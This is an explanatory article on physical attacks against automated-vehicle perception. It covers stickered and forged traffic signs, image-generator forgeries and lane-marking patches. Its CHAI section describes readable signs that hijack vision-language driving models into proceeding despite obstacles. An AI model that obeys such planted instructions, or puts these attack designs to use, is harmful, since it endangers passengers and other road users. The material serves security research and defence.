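# Deliberate physical manipulation of what automated vehicles perceive

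## How vehicles perceive, how they are approved, and what an attacker can change

An automated vehicle steers and brakes according to what its sensors measure, so a person who changes those measurements from outside can change how it drives without touching its software. Stickers on a road sign may be enough. An attacker can also project a picture onto the asphalt, aim laser pulses at a sensor or broadcast false satellite navigation signals. Chi, Msahli and colleagues (2025) argue in *Adversarial Attacks on Autonomous Driving Systems in the Physical World* that defenders usually have the advantage against digital attacks but struggle in the physical world, where an attacker has more freedom to work unnoticed.

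Regulators of automated vehicles were initially concerned with how a maker can show that a vehicle is safe in the road, weather and traffic conditions it was designed for, rather than with tampering. Whether a vehicle that meets that standard is also safe from tampering depends on details of how it perceives its surroundings and how it is approved.

### One stop sign, from camera to brakes

Suppose a car approaches a stop sign at 30 mph (48 km/h). Its camera takes perhaps twenty pictures a second. An object detector, a neural network trained on labelled road scenes, searches each picture and returns a box, a label and a confidence score for everything it recognises. Detection depends heavily on distance because the sign looks smaller from farther away. For a sign L metres wide and D metres away, a camera with focal length f produces an image of width s = fL/D, so the image is half as wide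 at 40 metres as at 20. For *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023) filmed an unaltered stop sign from the road and ran the footage through four detectors. One of them, YOLO v3, found the sign in 12% of frames at 25 to 30 metres, in 80% at 20 to 25 metres, and in every frame within 20 metres.

The detector processes each frame independently. The next stage, the tracker, links the detector's boxes from one frame to the next. It starts tracking a sign once the sign has been detected in a set number of consecutive frames, and drops it only after the sign has been missing for another set number. Wang and colleagues take settings of four and six frames from Apollo, the driving software of the Chinese company Baidu, and of four and forty from a research paper. At twenty frames a second and 30 mph, a vehicle travels 4 metres in six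 frames (0.3 seconds) and 27 metres in forty (two seconds). If the detector misses a sign for half a second, the tracker therefore drops it under Apollo's settings but keeps it under the research paper's. *SoK* (2022), a study of attacks on the AI components of driving software, attributes the poor performance of stop-sign attacks in its simulations mainly to the tracker, because the vehicle had registered the sign at a distance and continued to stop for it after close-range detection failed.

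A planner turns the tracked sign into a decision to halt at the stop line. A controller turns that decision into brake commands and continually corrects the car's speed to match the plan. In simulations by Wang and colleagues, a car travelling at 30 mph needed about 15 metres to stop, so if it first detects the sign any closer than that, it cannot stop before the line. With YOLO v3, the outcome therefore depends mostly on detection between 25 and 15 metres away, a stretch the car covers in three quarters of a second. Some vehicles instead use a single end-to-end model that maps sensor data directly to steering and pedals, with no separate tracker to retain a detected sign.

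A camera captures colour, shape and text, so vehicles use it to read signs, traffic lights and lane markings. LiDAR sends out laser pulses and times their return to build a cloud of points, each with a measured distance. Radar does much the same with radio waves; it renders shapes poorly but measures speed directly and works in fog. Satellite navigation (GNSS, which includes GPS) gives the vehicle's absolute position. Inertial sensors measure acceleration and rotation, so the vehicle can keep estimating its position in tunnels, although small errors add up.

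Most designs combine several of these. *A Taxonomy of System-Level Attacks on Deep Learning Models in Autonomous Vehicles* (Jamshidiyan Tehrani, Kim and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes multi-sensor fusion, which merges different kinds of sensor, from single-sensor fusion, which merges several inputs of one kind. The difference matters for security because two cameras looking at the same doctored sign may well make the same mistake, whereas a false satellite position can conflict with readings from the wheels and inertial sensors. *Development of Vision-Language Model-based GNSS Spoofing Detection for Autonomous Vehicle Navigation* (2026) describes defences that check for such conflicts by predicting the vehicle's next position from its other sensors and comparing the prediction with the satellite reading. Other sensors help less with a stop sign. LiDAR can confirm that a flat object stands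 on a post, but the vehicle still relies on the camera to read the sign.

### Approval for a stated set of conditions

Nobody can show that a vehicle drives safely everywhere, so makers limit their claims to an operational design domain (ODD), the set of conditions in which an automated driving function is designed to work. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), which governs the approval of fully automated vehicles in the EU, includes among these conditions restrictions on environment, geography and time of day, as well as traffic or road features that must be present or absent. In examples from ASAM, a standards association, a slow automated shuttle may have an ODD of predefined urban routes with pedestrians and cyclists, while a motorway system may have one of four-lane divided motorways in dry weather.

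Operational-domain assurance is the argument that a vehicle is safe because its maker analysed and tested it across its operational design domain (ODD) and because it stays within it. The maker first describes the conditions in the ODD, then samples scenarios from it. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) points out that no one can enumerate every driving situation, so the tests must cover the essential ones. The European Commission sorts scenarios into nominal scenarios (reasonably foreseeable situations within the ODD), critical scenarios (edge cases of exceptionally low probability, heavy rain, or low sun that glares into a camera) and failure scenarios, in which a component breaks down. The maker runs the sampled scenarios in simulation, on test tracks and on public roads.

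An authority then judges the result. Under the new United Nations rules, the manufacturer submits a safety case. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems* describes this as claims, arguments and supporting evidence that the system is free from unreasonable risk. In the EU text, risk is unreasonable if it exceeds that of a manually driven vehicle in comparable services and situations within the operational design domain (ODD). According to a session report on GlobalAutoRegs, a website that follows vehicle regulation, a co-chair of the drafting group explained that the UN rules rely more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring in service than on strict test methods with pass/fail criteria.

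After approval, manufacturers must collect data from vehicles on the road and report safety-relevant occurrences, so that the authority can check whether the safety argument still holds. When a vehicle can no longer drive as intended, because a part has failed or the weather is outside the ODD, it tries to reach a minimal risk condition, which the EU defines as a stable, stopped state that reduces the risk of a crash.

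The law on automated vehicles is still being settled. In June 2026 a UN vehicle forum approved the first global rules for fully automated driving systems, which were expected to enter into force within about a month, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). But the package contains two instruments, which become law in different ways. NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026), a notice from the US road safety regulator, explains that each country that has signed the underlying agreement starts its own process to write some or all of the global technical regulation into national law. The other instrument, draft UN Regulation 185, covers vehicle approval. According to a notification that the United Nations (2026) issued on 30 July, it will count as adopted only if no more than a fifth of the contracting parties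 object within six months, which means the end of January 2027 at the earliest.

The European Commission defines operational safety as the absence of unreasonable risk from hazards that arise without any fault in the system. The definition lists missed and false detections, disturbances such as fog, shadows and sunlight, and reasonably foreseeable misuse or errors by occupants and other road users. A missed stop sign is clearly a missed detection, but it is much less clear whether a person who tampers with the sign counts as a road user engaged in foreseeable misuse. Safety and security standards each cover part of this issue.

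### Snow on the sign, and a sticker

Developers train a detector on one set of examples and measure its error rate on another. The measured rate applies on the road only to the extent that the inputs there resemble the test examples. Distribution shift is a difference between the inputs used to train and test a model and those it receives in use.

A manufacturer can photograph snow-covered stop signs through a winter or two and count how often its detector misses them. It can then retrain the detector on the failures and, if the miss rate stays too high, exclude heavy snowfall from the operational design domain (ODD). This works because wind and gravity determine where snow settles, regardless of which parts of the image the detector relies on, so one winter's miss rate is a fair guide to the next.

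A person who designs a sticker to defeat a detector starts from that detector, or one like it, and searches for a pattern that makes it fail. This is adversarial shift, a change that someone causes on purpose and chooses for its effect on the system. If one sticker pattern in a million defeated a given detector, random testing would almost never come across it, and the test report would show an error rate near zero. An attacker searches for that pattern and, after finding it, can put it up at any number of junctions. The visible damage may also be slight enough that a human driver sees a rather shabby stop sign and stops.

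The ODD offers no obvious protection here. A vehicle that encounters a stickered sign on a dry afternoon, in a mapped suburb with light traffic, is still within a typical ODD. Monitoring for rain or darkness would detect no problem, so the vehicle would have no reason to seek a minimal risk condition.

### What the attacker changes, and what the attacker knows

In physical manipulation, the attacker changes the surroundings or the signals that reach a vehicle's sensors, while the system that processes the sensor data runs as built. Malware that edits camera images inside the vehicle, poisoned training data and forged messages between vehicles are different problems, although Jamshidiyan Tehrani and colleagues include all of them in their taxonomy. Tape on a sensor cover is a borderline case because the attacker has touched the vehicle. It makes sense to count it as physical manipulation,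 since the software is intact and only the incoming light has changed. Tape differs in practice from a sticker on a sign because an operator can inspect its own vehicles but not every sign in a city.

The best-known attacks on perception are of two kinds. A hiding attack, called removal in papers on LiDAR, stops the system from detecting a real object or sign. An appearing attack, which those papers call injection, makes it detect something that is not there. A car that misses a stop sign may cross a junction without stopping, and one that detects a phantom pedestrian may brake hard in front of a lorry. Other attacks cause the system to mistake a red light for a green one or misjudge which lane the vehicle is in. *Safety in Embodied AI* (2026) also distinguishes spoofing, which feeds a sensor false but physically plausible signals, from jamming, which drowns out the true ones. Jamming is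 cruder and usually easier to notice, because the sensor stops delivering usable data.

Researchers also have to state what their attacker knows. In a white-box attack, the attacker has full knowledge of the target system, including the detector's internal parameters, and can calculate which change to the image disrupts it most. A black-box attacker knows none of the internals but can try a transfer attack, which means designing the manipulation on a substitute model and using it on the real target, where it may not work. Wang and colleagues obtained the sign images from an earlier attack on a detector called Faster R-CNN and tried them on another pre-trained version of the same design. The signs went undetected in about 47% of frames at 40 to 45 metres, and in none at shorter distances. The team suspects that the difference between the versions caused the failure.

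Published success rates measure two different things. Model-level success is the share of frames or scans in which the perception model alone gives the wrong output. System-level success is the share of trials in which the complete vehicle function fails when it matters, for instance when the car runs over the stop line. In tests by Wang and colleagues, five published pairings of attack and detector averaged about 45% success at the model level but caused no stop-sign violations in simulated drives at 25 to 35 mph. Attacks that the team redesigned around the braking distance did cause violations. System-level evidence is scarcer than the size of the literature suggests. Jamshidiyan Tehrani and colleagues began with 9,748 search results up to January 2024, read 50 papers in full, and kept 21. They excluded papers that tested only on a dataset, reported no vehicle failure, or attacked sensor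 hardware without involving a learned model, so 21 is an undercount of papers on physical attacks in general.

### Four classes of vehicle

A demonstration on one kind of vehicle often turns into a headline about "self-driving cars". The label covers machines that have little in common.

Most cars on sale with automated steering and braking offer driver assistance, which a person has to supervise, stepping in when necessary. In its incident reporting, NHTSA distinguishes Level 2 driver assistance, in which the car steers and controls its speed under the driver's supervision, from automated driving systems. If an attack fools a driver-assistance system, an alert driver can still step in. The EU regulation for fully automated vehicles does not apply to these cars, so a failure in one provides little evidence about a vehicle approved under that regulation.

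Driverless taxis commonly carry several kinds of sensor and a detailed map, and operate in a limited area, so if an attack makes one camera misread the scene, the other sensors or the map may contradict it. If they don't, the software has to detect the problem and stop the vehicle by itself, because nobody is at the wheel.

Aircraft appear in this literature mostly as small drones. Two of the 21 papers in the taxonomy use printed patches to mislead a drone's camera, and in one of them the drone is lured away from the person it should follow. Neither experiment involved anything like a certified passenger aircraft. Aviation researchers do use the ODD, and *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* (2026) cites work that applies it to monitoring AI-based aircraft systems in operation.

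Much of the evidence on complete systems comes from research vehicles and simulators, because their software can be inspected and simulated crashes injure no one. Wang and colleagues, for example, filmed the signs with an iPhone and fed the measured detection rates into a simulator. The system they tested combined a general-purpose tracker, Apollo's planner, and speed control of the type used in OpenPilot, an open driver-assistance system. Their results apply to that combination, which no manufacturer sells. A production car with a different tracker setting or a second kind of sensor could perform better or worse against the same sign.

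## Altered and forged traffic signs

An attacker who puts a printed pattern on a stop sign cannot control the distance, angle or lighting at which car cameras capture it, so the same pattern has to mislead the detector in nearly all of the resulting images. A pattern calculated for a single photograph can stop working as soon as the camera moves, and the printer may not reproduce its colours accurately. Projected light can also change how a sign looks, but most published attacks on signs use print.

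### One pattern for many views

In *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017) got around these problems with a method called Robust Physical Perturbations (RP2), which later studies still use as a point of comparison. RP2 targets a classifier, a neural network that assigns one label to a whole picture.

Start with a single photograph x of a stop sign. The attacker wants to add a change δ to its pixels so that the classifier f returns a chosen wrong label y\*, such as a 45 mph speed limit. A loss function J measures how far the classifier's answer is from y\*. With white-box access, the attacker can adjust δ slightly to lower J and repeat until the label changes. RP2 does this for many pictures at once, with a single δ:

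minimise over δ:  λ‖M·δ‖ + NPS(M·δ) + average over i of J( f(xᵢ + Tᵢ(M·δ)), y\* )

The average allows the pattern to keep working on a road, because a pattern that works in only a few views scores badly. Each xᵢ is a picture of the sign under different conditions. Some are real photographs taken from various distances and angles and in varying light, and others are copies that the researchers cropped, warped or brightened by computer. Tᵢ fits the pattern to picture i, so that when the sign is seen at an angle, the pattern is too.

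The mask M confines the change to chosen areas of the sign, since an attacker can't alter the background. The team shaped these areas to look like ordinary graffiti. The first term keeps the change small, and λ sets the weight of that term. NPS, the non-printability score, penalises colours that a printer cannot produce.

A manufacturer would vary distance, angle and light when testing a sign reader across its operational design domain (ODD). An attacker who optimizes a pattern's average effect over the same conditions gets one designed to work throughout the ODD, not just at its edges.

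Researchers trained two classifiers and put black and white stickers on a real stop sign. In still photographs from 15 combinations of distance and angle, out to 40 feet (12 metres), the classifier trained on American signs classified the stop sign as a 45 mph speed limit sign every time. The researchers then drove towards the sign at up to 20 mph while filming with a smartphone. They sampled every tenth frame, and the classifier made the same error in 84.8% of them. It classified an unaltered stop sign correctly in every frame.

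The test conditions favoured the attack because the researchers had full access to the classifier and cropped each picture to the sign by hand before classifying it. With partly random cropping, about 70% of pictures on average received the attacker's label. A vehicle's detector has to find the sign in a whole street scene. *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (2017) reported that two common detectors, YOLO and Faster R-CNN, still recognised RP2's altered signs.

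In *Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors* (2018), the RP2 team (Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues) responded by adapting its attack to YOLO v2, a detector that divides a picture into 361 cells and proposes five boxes in each. To hide a sign, the pattern has to suppress all 1,805 candidate boxes instead of changing one label. The attack therefore uses the highest stop-sign probability in any box as its new loss and adjusts the pattern until that probability falls below the detector's threshold, which is 25% by default. The team also varied the sign's size and position in the training pictures, because a sign moves from cell to cell as a car approaches.

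Outdoors, YOLO v2 missed the sign in 72.5% of frames when a full-size poster covered it and in 63.5% when it carried stickers. Faster R-CNN, which the researchers had not used to design the poster, missed the poster-covered sign in 85.9% of frames in the laboratory but only 40.2% outdoors. These tests covered distances of up to 30 feet (9 metres), but a car at 30 mph needs about 15 metres to stop, so they don't show whether a car would already have detected the sign from farther away. Eykholt and colleagues also reported preliminary results for an appearing attack, in which stickers made the detector report a stop sign where there was none.

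### Thirty combinations on four production cars

Cars on sale run closed software, so an attacker must use a transfer attack. Before 2024, hardly anyone had checked whether such attacks work on these cars. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) ran the first large test, published as *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*. Some of them had also worked on the braking simulations described earlier.

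The researchers borrowed or rented four cars from model years 2023 and 2024. They list five candidates but don't say which one they left out: the Tesla Model 3, Toyota Camry, Nissan Sentra, Mazda CX-30 and Hyundai Tucson. One car recognises only stop signs, two recognise only speed limits and one recognises both, which makes five combinations of car and sign.

The team tried three published hiding attacks on each pair: the 2018 detector version of RP2 and two later designs, SIB (2019) and FTE (2022). None of the three had public code, so the team rebuilt them. Its versions roughly matched the original success rates for RP2 and FTE and exceeded the original rate for SIB. The team designed each attack once on each of two substitute detectors, YOLO v5 and Faster R-CNN, which made 30 combinations across the five pairs.

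The team ran the tests on the roof of a parking structure on sunny afternoons. For each combination, a driver started about 50 metres away, beyond the range at which the car normally detects a sign, and drove past it three times at 5 mph, the speed limit there. The team counted an attack as successful if the car failed to display the sign when a driver would need it, either before passing a stop sign or when passing a speed limit sign. All the cars displayed the unaltered signs in every run.

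The attack worked in all three runs for two of the 30 combinations and never worked for the other 28. The overall success rate was 6.67%, whereas the original papers reported an average of 51.6% when they transferred these attacks to unfamiliar detectors. The two successful attacks, RP2 designed on Faster R-CNN and SIB designed on YOLO v5, both hid the stop sign from the car that recognises both sign types. Neither hid the speed-limit sign from that car.

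A manufacturer could not have used the published transfer rates to predict which attacks would work on its car. FTE had the highest rate, 89.8%, and had already succeeded against one unnamed commercial model, yet it failed on all four cars. RP2 had the lowest, 18.9%, but hid the stop sign from one car every time.

Wang and colleagues estimate that their results apply to at least 33.2% of the sign-recognition systems sold in the United States in 2023. But they count all sales by the five listed brands, including the one they left out, and assume that every model from a brand behaves like the one tested. They also ran each combination only three times, and an attack that works 60% of the time would still fail all three runs about 6% of the time.

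Map data cannot explain the failures, because the signs stood on a roof, where no map would show a traffic sign. On a public road, a car that checks its camera against a map might handle a hidden sign even better. The team looked up sign recognition in the manuals and websites of 13 brands and found no evidence of such checks for 12 of them.

### What happens after a single detection

While investigating the failures, the team found that several cars keep a sign in memory for much longer than ordinary object tracking, which typically retains a missing object for three seconds at most. The team calls this spatial memorisation. The researchers showed a stationary car a sign for one or three seconds, removed the sign, waited 20, 40 or 60 seconds and then drove past the empty spot. Three of the four cars still behaved as if the sign were there in every run, and cleared it only after passing its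 position.

| Car and sign | Attack combinations tried | Combinations that worked | Sign still stored after 60 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car 1, stop sign | 6 | 0 | No |
| Car 2, stop sign | 6 | 2 | Yes |
| Car 2, speed limit | 6 | 0 | Yes |
| Car 3, speed limit | 6 | 0 | Yes |
| Car 4, speed limit | 6 | 0 | Yes |

Memorisation makes hiding a sign much harder. If the detector recognises the sign for even a moment on the approach, the car stores it, and later misses make no difference. Memorisation also makes an appearing attack easier, because a single false detection is enough to put a sign on the display.

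Memorisation can't fully explain the 28 failures, though, because Car 1 has no such memory and still resisted all six attacks. Car 2 does store stop signs, so the two successful patterns must have kept the sign hidden for almost the whole approach. The team suspects that manufacturers tune their detectors differently for different sign types, or that some cars run older models, but it could not inspect the software to check.

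Wang and colleagues turned memorisation into a pair of formulas. Let d be the distance from which the system normally detects a sign, v the car's speed, and t the shortest detection that makes the system store it. The approach then divides into m = d/(vt) segments, each just long enough for the system to store the sign. If fⱼ is the attack's success rate in segment j, the rates for the whole approach are:

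hiding:  SysHA = f₁ × f₂ × … × fₘ

appearing:  SysAA = 1 − (1 − f₁) × (1 − f₂) × … × (1 − fₘ)

A hiding attack has to succeed in every segment, so its success rates multiply. An appearing attack fails only if it fails in every segment, so its failure rates multiply. Researchers usually measure success in n distance bands they choose, such as every five metres. Each band then represents m/n segments, and the hiding formula becomes SysHA = ∏ fᵢ^(d/(nvt)), with one factor per band. The appearing formula changes in the same way.

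If a vehicle's approach to a sign is divided into five segments and an attack succeeds in half of the frames in each, hiding a sign and making a false one appear both have a 50% success rate when averaged over frames. Over the whole approach, hiding a sign requires success in all five segments, which has a probability of 0.5⁵, or 3.1%, if the segments are independent. Making a false sign appear requires success in only one segment, which has a probability of 1 − 0.5⁵, or 96.9%.

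These figures assume that success in one segment does not change the probability of success in the next. On a real road, the pattern, the light and the detector stay the same throughout the approach. If sunlight alone determined whether the pattern worked, and it worked on half of all afternoons, it would work in all five segments or in none, so hiding and appearing would each succeed 50% of the time. Real approaches probably fall between these cases, so 3.1% is likely too low for hiding and 96.9% too high for appearing.

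Hiding attacks are also more likely to work on a faster car, because it passes through fewer segments. If a system detects signs from 30 metres and needs a full second to store one, the approach has about 13 segments at 5 mph but just over two at 30 mph. With 50% success in each segment, a hiding attack would work less than once in 10,000 approaches at 5 mph and about once in five at 30 mph. If the formula is roughly right, the low speed of the car-park test made hiding attacks less likely to succeed, and the cars that store signs may be easier to deceive at road speed than the 28 failures suggest.

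The team also printed the three hiding attacks and tested them outdoors against detectors whose software it could inspect. It combined the results with the formula, averaging over speeds of 25 to 35 mph and storage times of up to one second.

| Attack | Frames, known detector | Whole approach, known detector | Frames, unfamiliar detectors | Whole approach, unfamiliar detectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
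| RP2 | 56.8% | 6.6% | 42.6% | 14.5% |
| SIB | 87.1% | 45.1% | 38.9% | 12.4% |
| FTE | 47.5% | 5.2% | 35.7% | 11.0% |

RP2 fell from 56.8% to 6.6% because it performed unevenly along the approach. Against the detector it was designed for, it hid the sign in 99.9% of frames at 20 to 25 metres and in all frames at 25 to 30 metres, but in only 10% at 5 to 10 metres. The score for the whole approach is a product of the rates at each distance, so one weak stretch is enough to lower it. Against detectors it was not designed for, RP2 was weaker on average but more consistent across distances, so it scored higher over the whole approach.

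The 6.6% is the chance that the car never stores the sign, not the chance that it runs the stop line. A car at 30 mph that first detects a stop sign at 7 metres will show it on the dashboard but fail to stop in time, and RP2 is weak at exactly that range. The 6.6% therefore understates the danger for a car that brakes by itself, and the per-frame rates at 15 metres and beyond matter more.

For appearing attacks, the formula can reverse a verdict based on frames. SIB has a hiding version and an appearing version, and the hiding version looks stronger when counted by frames. Over the whole approach, however, the appearing version succeeded more often, at 87.6% against 45.1% on the known detector and 64.2% against 12.4% on unfamiliar ones. Appearing attacks are also harder to defend against, because the defence has to work in every segment, while working in one is enough to defeat a hiding attack.

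### Forged signs from image generators

An appearing attack also does not require the attacker to touch a real sign, because the pattern can go on a billboard, a T-shirt or the back of a van. However, older patterns look like coloured noise, which people notice, and they tend to work only on the detector they were designed for.

Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025) address both problems in *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving*. Their method, DiffSign, uses a text-to-image diffusion model, which makes a picture from a written description by starting with random noise and removing it step by step. DiffSign adjusts the inputs to this model rather than individual pixels, and minimises L = Lₛ + λL_d. The detection loss L_d falls as the detector's confidence score for the target sign rises. The similarity loss Lₛ uses CLIP, a model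 that scores how well a picture fits a text, and falls as the picture comes to match a harmless description, such as a cartoon figure. As in RP2, the researchers warp the picture and place it on street backgrounds during the search, so that the result works from many viewpoints.

In a digital test on eight detectors, DiffSign's forged stop signs succeeded in 82.7% of cases on average. SIB's appearing pattern succeeded in 98.6% of cases on the detector it was designed for but averaged only 17.0% across the eight. The DiffSign team says it does not understand why its generated images transfer so well between detectors.

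In one of the paper's experiments, researchers removed single features from generated stop signs and compared detectors with 100 people. Without the lettering, only 19% of people recognised a stop sign, but detection succeeded 82% of the time. Detection fell to 69% without the colour and 62% without the shape. This suggests that people rely heavily on the word, while the detectors depend more on the octagon and the red. Many detectors can therefore identify a picture with the right shape and colour but no legible word as a stop sign, even though it may look like street art to a driver.

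The team filmed 60-centimetre posters outdoors from distances of up to 30 metres, at several angles and in three kinds of light. The detector reported the forged sign in 83.3% of frames. It reported the false 5 km/h speed limit in at least 96.6% of frames in every light, and the false stop sign in 85.4% of frames in sunshine but only 47.8% at night.

The researchers then tried DiffSign on two production cars from unnamed leading brands. The posters were meant to make one car recognise a false 5 km/h limit and the other a false "children crossing" sign. The researchers placed them directly ahead or off to one side and drove past ten times in each arrangement on a sunny afternoon, clearing the car's memory of the sign between runs. An observer in the back seat saw the false sign appear on the display in 97% of runs.

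That rate is far higher than the 6.67% for hiding attacks. The memorisation formula predicts a gap in this direction, but better patterns, different cars and different signs could also explain it. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that two cars and two sign types are a small sample. The test also recorded only what the cars displayed, so it is unknown whether either car would have slowed down for a false 5 km/h limit.

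The team tested driving behaviour only in simulation, where the car stopped for the forged stop sign in all ten runs but never for the older patterns, including SIB's. In a separate outdoor comparison, the detector recognised SIB's pattern only from about 15 metres, and DiffSign's from as far as 30 metres. SIB's appearing attack is strong by the memorisation formula, but it had no effect in the simulation because a car that detects a false sign late may show it on the dashboard without having time to brake.

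The forged signs are also more conspicuous than the attack rates might suggest. In a survey of 121 people, 21% thought that a DiffSign picture contained a real sign, compared with 90% for a genuine one. Only 41% thought the picture likely to appear in daily life, which is more than the 12% to 18% for most earlier patterns but still a minority.

Software that looks for suspicious patches did poorly. The attack still succeeded 83% of the time against NAPGuard. NutNet reduced that to 44%, but the detector then recognised only 4% of genuine signs, which makes it useless on a road. ContraNet, which compares what a picture appears to show with the detector's label, caught forgeries without text but missed those with text. Ma and colleagues suggest training detectors to pay more attention to the words on a sign. Forgers would then have to include legible text, which would let people spot the fake.

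### Signs that a model reads and obeys

Some experimental driving systems use a vision-language model to make decisions. Such a model takes pictures and written questions as input and answers in text. Unlike a conventional sign detector, which chooses from a fixed list of signs, it can read any sentence that someone writes on a board and may wrongly treat it as an instruction.

Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025) exploit this in *CHAI* (command hijacking against embodied AI) with signs that carry plain, readable instructions. The attack is black-box, but the attacker must be able to send the model test pictures and must know the standing instructions its developer gave it.

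A hand-held sign with an obvious command does not always work. In one example, the vehicle is waiting while pedestrians cross, and the model correctly ignores a sign telling it to proceed. When the researchers changed only the colours of the sign, the model gave the order to go. CHAI therefore searches over wording and appearance together. A second language model proposes short phrases, sees which ones succeed and suggests more. From the resulting list, an optimiser tries combinations of phrase and colour, keeps the best and samples new ones near them. The goal resembles RP2's average over views:

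maximise over π:  number of pictures i for which f(p, g(Iᵢ, π)) = yᵢ

Here π is the phrase and colours, and g places the sign in picture Iᵢ. The model f receives that picture along with its usual questions p, and yᵢ is the command the attacker wants. Because one sign has to work in many pictures, it has a good chance of working in a scene the attacker never saw.

The driving test used DriveLM, a system that prompts a vision-language model with a series of questions about the road before choosing an action. With OpenAI's GPT-4o as the model, the signs produced the attacker's command in 81.8% of cases, and in 81.9% of pictures that the optimiser had not used. Without a sign, the model gave that command in 2.1% of those pictures.

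InternVL2.5, a smaller open model, gave the attacker's command in 51.3% of unused pictures with the sign and 33.1% without any sign, so the attack added only about 18 percentage points. Both models date from 2024, so these rates do not reliably predict how newer ones would respond.

Wording mattered more than colour. In tests with GPT-4o that aimed to make the vehicle proceed, phrases chosen at random from the list succeeded in 58.3% of cases when their colours were optimised. Optimised phrases in plain colours succeeded in 66.2%, and optimising both raised the rate to 84.2%. Signs in Chinese, Spanish and a mixture of Spanish and English also worked in the examples shown, so an attacker could choose a language that few passers-by read.

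In the DriveLM test, the researchers digitally pasted the signs into recorded street pictures and noted the model's answers, so the 81.8% measures those answers and not how a car drove. In a flight simulator, they let the model control a drone, and a sign on a debris-strewn roof diverted the drone there in 92% of runs. Without the sign, the drone always chose the clear roof.

CHAI also tested printed signs on a small robot car while a second robot blocked its path. The correct command was to stop, and the attack succeeded if the model issued a command to continue. GPT-4o did so in 87.8% of cases when the sign was on the other robot and in 92.5% when it stood to one side, compared with 4.3% without a sign. For InternVL2.5, the corresponding figures were 54.3%, 42.1% and 17.4%. These percentages are based on photographs taken by the car's camera under varied lighting and from different positions,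 not on counts of collisions. CHAI includes no test on a production vehicle.

In its written reasons for the decision, GPT-4o identified the other robot and noted that moving forward could cause a collision, but then took the sign as "suggesting it is safe to move forward". Better object detection would not have helped here, because the model had detected the robot and gave the sign more weight.

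Burbano and colleagues propose filtering text out of the images or suspicious commands out of the models' answers, and training models to resist such instructions. They note that a car on a public road can't ignore all unfamiliar text, because a road worker may hold up a board telling drivers to stop or go round an obstruction. It also can't accept instructions only from people it can authenticate, because the worker is a stranger. The car has to judge whether an instruction makes sense given what else is in front of it, and GPT-4o usually misjudged this when pedestrians were on the crossing.

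## Patterns on road surfaces and obstacles

An automated car continuously measures the shape of lane markings and steers by it, so an attacker who distorts the detected shape can steer the car while the lane detector still reports two clear lines. Patterns on the road, other vehicles or clothing can also make the car detect an obstacle that isn't there, miss a real one or misjudge its distance.

### From painted lines to a steering command

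*Dirty Road Can Attack* (Sato, Shen and colleagues, 2020) describes how lane keeping usually works. The software crops a picture from the front camera to the road ahead, and a neural network marks points along the lane lines. The software then fits a smooth curve through the points on each side and plans a path midway between the two curves. A controller calculates the steering angle that keeps the car on this path. A final step limits how quickly the steering can change, to 0.25° per hundredth of a second in the system the team studied.

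Because of this limit, a single bad picture does almost no harm. Even if it makes the controller command a 90° turn, the steering can move only 1.25° before the next picture arrives. At 45 mph (72 km/h), that shifts the car sideways by at most 0.3 millimetres.

An error that lasts is much more serious. As the steering keeps turning, the car follows an ever tighter curve. The curve changes the car's heading, and the heading carries it sideways. If v is the car's speed and k is the rate at which the curvature of its path increases, the sideways displacement after t seconds is roughly

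y = k v² t³ / 6

Normally, when the car drifts slightly, the lane lines shift in the camera's picture and the controller steers back. If the detected lines are wrong, the controller steers towards the middle of a lane that doesn't exist. An error that lasts twice as long moves the car eight times as far sideways.

This feedback also makes the attack harder than one that uses a sign. Once the car starts to drift, its camera films the road from a new position, so the pattern has to keep working from places the car reaches only because of the attack.

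### Stickers in front of a Tesla

In 2019, Tencent Keen Security Lab, a research group at the Chinese company Tencent, published *Experimental Security Research of Tesla Autopilot*, which described the first well-known test on a production car. The researchers broke into the driving computer of a Tesla with 2018 software so they could feed pictures to its neural network and read out the detected lanes. They then tried what they had learned on a real road, using only physical markings.

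The team first tried to hide a lane line. Patches around the left line removed it from the car's display, but even the smallest version that worked was conspicuous enough to alert a driver. They concluded that the lane detector was robust against this kind of attack and suspected that Tesla had trained it on many broken or partly covered lines.

A lane detector that accepts fragments of a line might also accept marks that aren't part of one. Researchers placed a few small stickers on the ground at an intersection, and a self-steering car mistook them for a continuation of its right lane line. Halfway across the intersection, it mistook the real left line for the right one and drove into the oncoming lane.

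Tencent Keen Security Lab describes this one scene without giving the number of runs or the time a driver would have had to react. It recommends that cars learn to recognise when a lane leads into oncoming traffic. According to The Drive's *You Can Fool Tesla's Autopilot by Placing Small Stickers on the Ground*, Tesla replied that the researchers had altered the car's physical surroundings and that the driver has to step in when Autopilot makes a mistake.

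### A dirty patch on a marked road

The stickers worked where the road had no lane lines. Sato and colleagues asked whether an attack could also succeed on clearly marked roads, which lane keeping is designed for. They also required the car to leave its lane within 2.5 seconds, which they take as the average time a driver needs to react to a hazard. To cross the line, the car must move sideways 0.735 metres on a highway or 0.285 metres on a narrower local road.

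The pattern looks like a stained repair to the asphalt. It is grey, darker than the lane lines, and leaves the real lines visible. To design it, the researchers predicted where each steering error would take the car and adjusted the next camera image to match that position.

The team had no access to a private test track, so it never drove a car over a full-size printed patch. Instead, it ran four tests, each covering part of the sequence from patch to crash.

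| Test | Real components | Simulated or inserted components | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded drives | Video from 40 stretches of road | Patch and the car's movement | Car left its lane in 97.5% to 100% of 80 scenarios, after about 0.9 seconds on average |
| Miniature road (1:12) | Printed patch, OpenPilot camera | No moving car | Steering command of 24.5° to the left, compared with 0.9° to the right without the patch |
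| Driving simulator | OpenPilot software | Road, car and patch | Car hit a barrier or an oncoming lorry in every run |
| Toyota Camry at 28 mph | Car and its safety functions | False lane data inserted into the software | Car hit cardboard boxes in 10 of 10 runs, and in none of 10 without the false data |

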